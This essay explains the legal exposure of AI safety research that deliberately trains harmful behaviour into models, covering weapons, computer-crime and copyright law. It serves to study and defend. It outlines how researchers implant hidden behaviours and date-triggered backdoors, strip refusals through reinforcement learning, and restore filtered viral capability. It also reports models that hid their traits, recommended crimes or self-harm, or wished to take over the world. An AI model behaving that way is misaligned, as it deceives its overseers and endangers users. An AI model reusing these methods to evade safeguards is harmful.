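# Legal exposure of AI safety research that deliberately trains harmful model behavior

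## How safety researchers train harmful behavior, and how a law can reach them

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how people can prevent it. Some of this research requires a harmful system to study. Researchers take an ordinary language model and train it to deceive its users, write software with security holes, give bad medical advice, or answer questions about pathogens as well as it can. They then measure the resulting model, check whether anyone can detect the harmful behavior, or try to remove it.

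Safety researchers usually train harmful behavior by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. This produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with a copy can run.

Laws on weapons, computer crime, abuse imagery and, since 2024, AI itself define prohibited acts broadly enough to cover some of this work, though few of them mention safety research. Whether a project breaks one of these laws depends on what the researchers did with the model, what they knew at the time, who came into contact with the result, and whether the law has an exception that covers it.

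### Why researchers train the behavior in

Safety researchers deliberately train some AI models to show a harmful trait so that they can study it. They call such a model a model organism, a term from biology, where researchers breed mice with a particular disease in order to study the disease. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each with one hidden behavior from a list of 14 that includes flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The team implanted each behavior by training the model either on 3,000 sample conversations that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then disclosed their behavior when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides something competently, so the team trained them again not to disclose it.

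A language model acting as an automated investigator then tried to work out what was wrong with each model. The investigator named the right behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool. The team could calculate these percentages only because it knew the right answer for every model. An auditor who prompts a commercial model for a week and finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no harmful behavior or hides it well.

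Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully, as an adversary would, mostly by writing clever prompts. But anyone can download, run and retrain a model with open weights, so testers retrain these models too, to find the worst they could do in hostile hands. This is called malicious fine-tuning. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and the Chinese developer Z.AI now recommend it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, because ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on the worst behavior. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains the same advice, which requires a developer to deliberately build the most dangerous version of its own model that it can.

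A manipulation evaluation tests whether a model can change people's beliefs or actions by deceptive or exploitative means. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) got manipulative behavior out of a model by instructing it, without retraining. But instructions may not show the full danger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), training methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting methods by as much as 27%. Training raised a small open model's effect on opinions from about 6 percentage points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial system, while leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average.

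The argument that researchers had to train the harmful behavior is therefore very strong for a detection study or an open-weight release, but weaker for a persuasion test on a big commercial model. This difference will matter wherever a law protects only necessary research.

### Insecure code, bad advice and a worst-case model

Some of the harmful behavior in these projects surprises even the people doing the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. Nothing in the training set concerned violence, crime or the future of humanity, but the resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

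*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in the controls, where the answers contained secure code or the code was insecure but the request framed it as educational. Insecure code alone therefore did not cause the effect. The natural reading is that something about giving it to a user who had no legitimate reason to want it did.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated correct and insecure answers to the original programming requests, trained a copy of GPT-4o on each set, and asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Only the copy trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers.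 They then moved beyond code, generating 6,000 queries in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. One model trained only on bad advice about cars answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

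The misalignment was also easy to correct. About 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely in a model trained on insecure code.

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, deliberately reproduced what had first appeared by accident. They trained models on three kinds of bad advice (medical, financial and about extreme sports) and released the models for others to study. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), whose own experiments reused the three datasets, this training can lead a model to recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world in reply to unrelated questions. But when the *Activation Oracles* team mixed each dataset with an equal amount of ordinary chat and trained six models, only one showed a significant effect, in 18% of its answers. The effect is sensitive to the proportion of bad advice in the training data, and a researcher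 who uses this method cannot fully predict how the resulting model will behave.

Asking a model whether it is misaligned also doesn't reliably show whether it behaves harmfully. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports on versions of one open model fine-tuned on six narrow harmful datasets. Among the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems.

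In OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained harmful behavior into the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. They wanted to know before its release what a skilled attacker could turn it into, so they acted as an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

The researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, giving it a web browser and expert material that included laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they gave it a terminal and 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

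Results from one biology test show why the researchers retrained the model. The test consists of free-response questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. Testing only the release version would have shown that the refusals worked, but not what the model could do without them.

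The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on every in-house biology test but one, where it led by a single point. Its hacking scores stayed below o3's throughout, though neither model solved any of the simulated network tasks without hints. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The team kept the retrained weights private and described its methods only in outline. It acknowledged that it might not have reached the model's maximum capability. It also had not retrained rival open models in the same way, so the comparison made them look safer than they were.

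Models have advanced a lot since then, and the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The practice has spread, and people outside the developer now also work with deliberately unprotected models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave the biosecurity nonprofit early access to several variants of its new flagship model in October 2026. One variant had no biological safeguards. Another, with only its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio reported this.

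Training harmful behavior has also become cheap, at least for small specialized models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers of such models often leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, then restored the lost ability by fine-tuning them on the missing sequences. In the most expensive case this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79, so even researchers without a legal department can afford work that creates legal exposure.

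### What makes something an offense

The US Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) breaks a federal crime into a constitutional basis for the law, a prohibited act, a mental state and a penalty. For a research project, the act and the mental state matter most.

A law may prohibit making, possessing, using or distributing something, and a single research project involves several of these acts. One person may collect the training data, another train the model, a third run it and save its outputs, and a fourth send a copy to a colleague at another university. A law against distribution applies only to the fourth person, while a law against possession may apply to all four, as well as to anyone who only stores the files.

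The mental element is what a person must know, intend or recklessly disregard to be guilty. American federal law has no standard set of definitions for it, and courts sometimes borrow from the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the Code's four levels with customers at a rooftop restaurant above a crowd:

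| Mental state | The customer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | throws a glass at a rival fan, hoping to hit them | a conscious aim to bring about the result |
| Knowingly | drops a glass on the crowd without caring to hit anyone | awareness that the result is practically certain |
| Recklessly | leaves a glass on the ledge, aware that it could fall | awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
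| Negligently | leaves it there without thinking | no awareness, where a reasonable person would have had it |

A few offenses, called strict liability offenses, require no mental state. They generally concern things like explosives and toxic substances, which are dangerous enough that anyone handling them should realize they are probably regulated.

Conduct that meets both the act and mental elements of an offense can still escape liability through an exclusion or a defense, and the difference matters in practice. An exclusion puts an activity outside the law's scope, so no offense arises, while a defense is a ground for acquittal when the conduct otherwise fits the offense. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, but a legislature may require the accused to prove a defense, usually by showing that it is more likely true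 than not. English courts sometimes read such a requirement less strictly, so that the accused need only produce some evidence for the defense, which the prosecution must then disprove.

A clear exclusion lets a laboratory's lawyer approve a project in advance. Under a defense, researchers should keep very good records, and police may still seize the servers before anyone looks at those records. A research exception that reads like an exclusion can still operate as a defense in court, because the Supreme Court held in *McKelvey v. United States* (1922) that when an exception sits in a separate clause of a statute, the person relying on it must raise and establish it.

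Prosecutors also have discretion, and a charging policy is their published guidance on when to bring cases. Such a policy can reassure researchers, because a prosecutor who has promised in writing to leave good-faith work alone is usually reluctant to justify an exception. But it does not bind courts, the next administration can withdraw it, and a federal policy does not bind state prosecutors.

It also gives no protection against civil liability. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment, which can include prison. In a civil case, a private person, a company or a regulator seeks money or a court order. They normally have to show only that their version is more likely than not, and often need to prove no more than carelessness. Even if no prosecutor would charge a researcher, a participant in an experiment could sue them, or an agency could fine them.

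### Why "knowingly" catches a researcher

A statute might make it a crime to "knowingly train an AI model to encourage suicide." A researcher building a test for suicide-prevention filters would be guilty under that wording if they chose training examples because they encourage suicide, then checked that the model had learned to do the same, because they were practically certain of the result. Wanting to protect people is a good motive, but it does not cancel that knowledge. It may persuade a prosecutor to drop the case or a judge to pass a light sentence.

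Suppose the statute covers only someone who trains such a model "with intent to cause harm to a person." The prosecution then has to prove that harm was the researcher's conscious aim. The researcher knows the model will behave harmfully but has made sure that nobody is exposed to it. The study plan, the locked server and the absence of any real user are all evidence that the researcher didn't aim to harm anyone.

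The position of the mental-state word in a statute matters as much as the choice of word. A ban on "knowingly causing injury by means of an AI model" would also spare the researcher, because "knowingly" applies to the injury and no injury occurs. In *Mens Rea*, a longer Congressional Research Service study, Foster (2021) lists among the recurring questions in federal cases whether a statute has a mental-state requirement at all and, if so, which parts of the offense it covers. Legislators writing AI laws have good reason to settle both points in the text.

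Intent requirements usually protect researchers, but some statutes concern an intent to deceive or influence, which researchers are much more likely to have than an intent to harm. Anyone running a manipulation evaluation on people intends the model to influence them, often while hiding its goal, because otherwise there would be nothing to measure.

Recklessness is harder to predict, and it becomes a serious question once a model leaves the laboratory. Before 2025, a researcher could honestly say that nobody expected a model trained on faulty code to start recommending crimes. After the work of Betley, Wang and colleagues, and the others, that is hard to say about a model one has published. A researcher could still argue that they were not reckless under the Model Penal Code, because the risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial, and the value of the research counts toward justification.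 A court would decide how much that value counts, so it is hard to rely on when planning an experiment.

### Four test cases

The same four hypothetical projects can serve as test cases for each body of law. All of them closely resemble work that researchers have done or have good reason to do.

Case A is a coding model with a trigger. A university laboratory fine-tunes an open-weight model to write sound code unless a certain date or phrase appears in the request, in which case it inserts a security vulnerability. Hubinger and colleagues did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using the year given in the prompt as the trigger, and the insecure code in the Betley experiment derives from theirs. The laboratory wants to find out whether existing tools can detect this backdoor. Nobody outside the laboratory runs the flawed code. The team later wants to publish the weights, as Sheshadri and colleagues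 did with theirs, so that others can try their own detectors.

Case B is a chatbot trained to encourage self-harm or to manipulate the people who talk to it. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had simulated high-risk users talk to Replika, a popular companion app, and found that it frequently mirrored or normalized talk of self-harm and disordered eating. They tested an existing product, whereas the team in case B trains the fault in so that it can vary the fault's strength and see how strong it must be before a safety filter detects it. The team starts with other language models playing vulnerable users, so no one can be hurt at this stage. But simulated users are useful only to the extent that they resemble real ones, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a human being changes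 their mind. The team therefore moves on to adult volunteers. An ethics board is very unlikely to let volunteers talk to the self-harm version, so the realistic second stage uses the manipulative one.

In case C, a team tunes an open-weight model for the greatest biological and hacking capability it can reach, much as Wallace and colleagues did. It publishes test scores and an outline of the method but keeps the weights secured. The team may work for the developer, before release, or it may be an outside group that downloaded the model. The outside group has the same scientific reasons for the work but far less protection. It has no security department and perhaps no lawyer, and the developer's license may forbid the project. In either case, the finished weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and someone has to decide whether to keep them.

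In Case D, which involves no harmful training, a company is about to release an image model and wants to know whether it can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The direct test is to ask the model for some, but if it complies, the testers have an image that many countries forbid anyone to make or possess.

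## Biological and chemical weapons law since 1972: peaceful purposes, licenses and reviews

A vaccine laboratory and a weapons program may grow the same bacterium. Banning the bacterium outright would also stop the vaccine work, so the modern weapons bans make legality depend on why someone holds the material and how much they hold. Of the four test cases, these laws matter most for the biological half of case C, in which a team tunes a model for the greatest dangerous capability it can reach.

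### The peaceful-purpose test

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, Article I commits member states never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the kind and the amount. The full text from the National Academies Press includes a second paragraph that extends the ban to weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article I lists development, but not research, among the forbidden acts, and it doesn't define where research becomes development.

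The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, so the US Congress turned it into criminal law for individuals in 1990. Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon." It also covers attempts, conspiracies and knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization do any of these things. The original definition of "for use as a weapon" excluded anything done for a prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purpose.

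Congress reversed that definition in October 2001. The phrase now includes developing or possessing an agent for anything other than prophylactic, protective, "bona fide research" or other peaceful purposes. The new wording adds an express mention of research, but it also apparently allows prosecutors to prove the weapon element by showing that the accused had no peaceful purpose, without showing a plan to attack anyone. The amendment created a lesser offense, with a maximum of ten years in prison, of knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. A sincere scientist who kept far more of a toxin than any experiment needed could be guilty of this offense.

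The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes the research wording as an exemption. For the possession offense, it is probably an exclusion, because it appears in the sentence that defines the crime. For the weapon offense, it appears in a separate definition, which gives a prosecutor some basis for invoking the *McKelvey* rule on exceptions. Intuitive arguments about purpose would go to the jury in either case.

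The statute does not define "bona fide research," so a court would have to decide whether the term covers, for example, work by a hobbyist with no institutional affiliation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also allows peaceful uses but sets numerical limits. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include research, medicine, industry, agriculture and protection against chemical attack. For the substances in Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list, which includes nerve agents, a country may hold at most one tonne in total. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without a declaration under the treaty. Above that, it needs its government's approval and may not exceed 10 kilograms a year.

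Under a purpose test, an ordinary substance can also count as a weapon. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the statute that implements the chemical treaty after she spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door, car and mailbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out her conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to reach a purely local crime.

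### Licenses that ignore purpose

The select agent rules require anyone who wants to hold a listed pathogen or toxin, such as the plague bacterium, to register with the government first, much as laboratories register to work with controlled drugs. Registrants must also undergo background checks, maintain security plans and accept inspections. Congress chose advance controls because it did not want to rely on judging motives afterwards when the organisms were the most dangerous ones.

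Under section 175b of the U.S. Code, knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration, or transferring one to a person the sender has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered, carries up to five years in prison. Doing good research is not a defense to either charge. Knowingly making, acquiring or possessing the smallpox virus carries at least 25 years, with an exception only for work by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

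The big advantage of a license over a purpose test is that a laboratory knows whether an experiment is legal before it begins. But licensing also means that a well-meaning scientist can commit an offense through bad paperwork.

### Butler and Kurtz

Thomas Butler, chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical center, studied plague. In April 2002 he collected samples from patients in Tanzania and brought cultures home. The following January he reported that 30 vials were missing from his laboratory, and the FBI arrived within hours. He eventually told agents that he had destroyed the vials by accident.

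The charges that followed concerned transport, false statements, tax and money. Prosecutors first indicted Butler on 15 counts, then raised the total to 69 by adding charges about his contracts with drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *United States of America versus Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005). The jury convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of which concerned the contracts. The other three arose from plague samples he had sent back to Tanzania: an illegal export, illegal transport of hazardous material and a false statement on the waybill. The jury acquitted him of every charge about bringing the bacteria into the United States and of lying to the FBI. He received two years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the result.

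At his sentencing in federal court, Butler said that the bacteria belonged to the Tanzanian government, which needed them to continue the joint research. According to a supporter's summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the judge found no "evil or terroristic intent" and accepted that the Commerce Department would have granted a permit if Butler had asked for one. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare* reported that by then Butler had agreed to retire and pay the university $250,000, and had surrendered his medical license.

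Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, used harmless bacteria in installations about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, emergency workers noticed his laboratory equipment, and federal agents searched the house. They investigated him under section 175, but the grand jury returned no weapons charge. It indicted Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, for mail and wire fraud involving $256 worth of bacteria that Ferrell had ordered for him from a supplier. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. A judge later dismissed the indictment against Kurtz, in 2008.

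The purpose exception kept both men from being tried for making a weapon. But it covered only the weapons offense, and once an alarming investigation had started, prosecutors found other offenses in which a peaceful purpose made no difference. Most of Butler's convictions were about money, so his case is a poor example of pure persecution, but it still gives an AI laboratory good reason to check its export position, grant certificates and suppliers' terms as carefully as it checks the weapons statute.

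### What the government will pay for

Funding conditions add further controls. The US policy of May 2024 on dual-use research, meaning research that someone could also use to cause harm, required institutions and funders to review certain experiments on pathogens. It encouraged them to look at risky computational models too, but did not require it.

That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful, such as by helping it spread) and ordered a replacement for the policy within 120 days. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially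 risks any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. Research that might produce one of them needs a review by an independent board before it can receive funding.

The ban does not cover purely computational work, even using models to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern," such as an institution in a country the government has listed. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a qualifying agent from a computational design. The administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of barring funds for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

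Case C may therefore continue as long as the work stays on a computer and has no listed foreign partner. If the team wants to check whether its model's answers work, a laboratory trial would be more convincing than test scores, but a trial that altered a pathogen could bring the whole proposal under the ban.

Breaking the policy is not in itself a crime, but an institution that does so can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a recipient who knowingly certifies something false. Most of this does not yet apply to privately funded laboratories, though the policy includes a commitment to explore further measures that would cover them.

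Microbiologists have objected to the breadth of the definitions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that shutting down whole categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's strategy chief, would rather the government invest in safe facilities and training.

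Much of the guidance needed to implement the policy was still missing in late 2026. In July, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it was working on implementation. Funders had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes updated that month, still said that projects NIH had identified as potentially dangerous were paused until the agency set its own requirements.

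### The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the best-known early AI case, an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The small American company's software normally steered its search for new drugs away from toxic molecules. For a Swiss government laboratory's conference on weapons risks, the team made the software favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

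The team made none of these substances, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would have worked. No prosecution followed, and it is hard to see what charge would have applied. The chemical treaty and the American statute apply to toxic chemicals, and a computer model of a molecule is not a chemical. If a court treated design as an early stage of developing a weapon, the team could argue that its purpose was protective. Synthesizing even a few grams of VX to check a prediction would have carried far more legal risk.

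### Whether a model can be a weapon

Section 175 has the same gap for biology. The U.S. government policy repeats the federal definition of a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material, or a natural, engineered or synthesized component of either, capable of causing disease or other specified damage. Model weights don't meet this definition, and neither does a protocol or genetic sequence that the model writes, until someone physically makes what it describes. A model that answers questions isn't a "delivery system" either, which means a living carrier or equipment specifically designed to deliver or spread an agent.

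A prosecutor would have a stronger case arguing that the model helped someone else develop a weapon. Giving the weights to a group known to be building a biological weapon could be criminal assistance, whatever the legal status of the file. The team in case C helps no such group. It has a research purpose and keeps the weights secured, and it can prove both with its study plan.

Section 842(p) of Title 18, which Congress passed in 1999, forbids teaching or distributing information about how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological and chemical ones, and carries up to 20 years in prison. The government must prove either that the speaker intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or that the speaker gave it to a particular person knowing that this person intended to use it that way.

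This standard is hard to meet. Publishing test scores and an outline of the method, as OpenAI did after its malicious fine-tuning, falls far short of it. Even a team that released the weights expecting that some stranger would eventually misuse them would probably fall outside section 842(p), because recklessness is not enough. This is fairly uncomfortable from a safety point of view, since a careless release could do far more damage than deliberately teaching one person.

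In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The prosecution need not prove any terrorist aim. A folder of detailed answers from a biology-tuned model could fall under this section. The accused has a defense if they had a reasonable excuse, and since 2019 the Act has expressly recognized academic research as one. A company's safety team would have to argue that its work deserves the same treatment.

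### Sharing the weights abroad

Export controls come closer to covering case C because they apply to information as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department's rules control "technology" for developing or producing listed items, which include many pathogens and toxins. Sending such technology to another country is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. Whether a set of weights contains controlled technology is unclear. The argument that it does is much stronger for a model trained on unpublished production protocols than for one trained only on published textbooks.

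Universities usually rely on the fundamental-research exclusion. Under it, the rules do not cover technology and software from research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, if the researchers intend to publish the technology and software and have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions on doing so. The scores and the outline in case C easily qualify.

The weights probably don't qualify for the exclusion for published software, because the team has decided never to publish them. If they contain controlled technology, sending them privately to a trusted colleague abroad could require an export license. Posting them publicly would generally exempt them. The exclusion works well for ordinary science, where openness is a sign of good faith, but here it favors public release, which is more dangerous than private sharing.

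The rules also restrict exports and other support that an American knows will contribute to a biological or chemical weapons program. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which a prosecutor can infer from deliberate avoidance of the facts. Such knowledge is easier to prove than the intent section 842(p) requires. A team that wants an overseas partner to examine its model should first resolve any license requirement, a step Butler skipped.

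### Controlling the training data

Since weapons law mostly begins to apply when somebody handles a physical agent, some researchers want new controls at an earlier point. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose to restrict the data from which a model could learn to design a dangerous pathogen. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access at each step:

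| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross species, persist or avoid detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
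| 4 | How changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data. They could not remove the raw weights of a model trained on high-hazard material from that environment. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, with fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Unlike the funding policies, the rules would bind private companies as well as grantees.

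For case C, the proposal would provide a way to get permission in advance, which the weapons statutes lack. It would also make the project harder. An outside team could no longer collect the most dangerous new data and train on it on its own systems, so it might understate what a well-supplied attacker could do. An approved team could run that test inside the secure environment if the board accepted deliberately harmful training as a legitimate use. The proposed agreements would bar malicious or unduly dangerous projects, and a board could decide either way on whether this one is unduly dangerous.

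The scientific case is promising but incomplete. Bloomfield and colleagues cite evidence that leaving viral data out of training weakens biological models on viral tasks, and that fine-tuning on such data restores some of that ability. But they concede that some models predict how well a virus will function from its sequence, without the laboratory measurements that the proposal's higher levels protect. If that approach generalizes, Bloomfield and colleagues would have to redraw the levels. Their rules would also cover only newly created data, so the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore a filtered model for less than $80 would remain available to anyone.

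## Computer-crime law since 1986: authorization, hacking tools and protection for security researchers

Computer-crime law depends mainly on permission, unlike weapons law, which depends largely on purpose. If a bank hires a consultant to break into its network, the bank's consent makes the work legal, though the consultant may run the same programs as a thief. Someone who breaks in without that consent usually commits an offense, even if they only wanted to warn the bank.

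Most safety research carries little risk under the authorization rule, because a team needs nobody else's permission to train and test a model on its own computers. But a test may reach someone else's computer, and some countries also punish people for making or sharing hacking tools, even if nobody breaks in.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. Its broadest offense is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. This applies to any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, in practice almost any computer connected to the internet. A separate offense is knowingly sending a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization. The Act also lets victims sue, usually once they have lost at least $5,000 in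 a year.

Robert Tappan Morris, one of the first people convicted under the Act, said he had been running an experiment. In November 1988, as a graduate student at Cornell, he released a self-copying program that he meant to spread quietly and demonstrate weaknesses in network security. It copied itself faster than he expected and crashed thousands of machines. Morris argued that he never intended any damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court held that the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access. He received probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

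Congress later split the damage offense into grades for intentional damage, reckless damage and any damage at all. The two lower grades still require intentional access without authorization, so they do not cover a researcher whose experiment never deliberately accesses anyone else's computer.

For decades it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service made access unauthorized. A group of academics wanted to create fake job seekers and employers on hiring sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the academics sued the government before starting. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded that violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. It then dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was legal under that reading.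 The ruling is helpful, but as a trial court decision it doesn't bind other courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he could use for police work. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. Because Van Buren was allowed into the database, using it for an improper purpose did not violate the Act.

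The Court expressly left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or a contract can too. This matters to anyone who tests a commercial model through an ordinary account in ways the provider forbids.

### The 2022 charging policy

Under the chapter *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* in the US Department of Justice's manual, last updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless code or configuration, and not just a contract or terms of service, divides the computer into separate areas. Breaking the terms of a public web service is not enough. But once a researcher has received and understood a clear cease-and-desist letter from the owner, prosecutors will treat any further access as unauthorized.

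Under the chapter, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the accused carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability." The researcher must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

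The DOJ's charging policy does not "create a right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law," so a researcher charged anyway could not have the case dismissed by citing it. The policy also does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns.

The definition fits a person who finds and reports a flaw in someone's product better than it fits AI research. A team that tests its hacking model on a stranger's server mainly wants to learn about the model. It would therefore struggle to show that it accessed the server "solely" to find or fix a flaw there, or that the results primarily help servers of that kind.

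### Breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who breaks the encryption on a car's control program to inspect it can violate the section without pirating anything.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The exemption for security research is at 37 C.F.R. 201.40(b)(18). It applies to computer programs on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on someone else's system with the owner's or operator's authorization. The work must be solely for good-faith security research. The exemption defines that term in nearly the same words as the charging policy, which took its wording from the Register's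 2021 recommendation. The researcher also must not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

The protection is narrow. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a 2026 post by the researchers' advocacy project disclose.io, points out that, under the regulation, the protection "is not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability" under other laws, including the CFAA. The Librarian can exempt breaking a lock but not distributing lock-breaking tools, which is a separate offense. The definition also concerns security flaws, which leaves out much AI testing, such as tests for discrimination or toxic output. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a petition to cover such work failed in 2024, partly because the Copyright Office did not think that common techniques such as jailbreak prompts violated section 1201.

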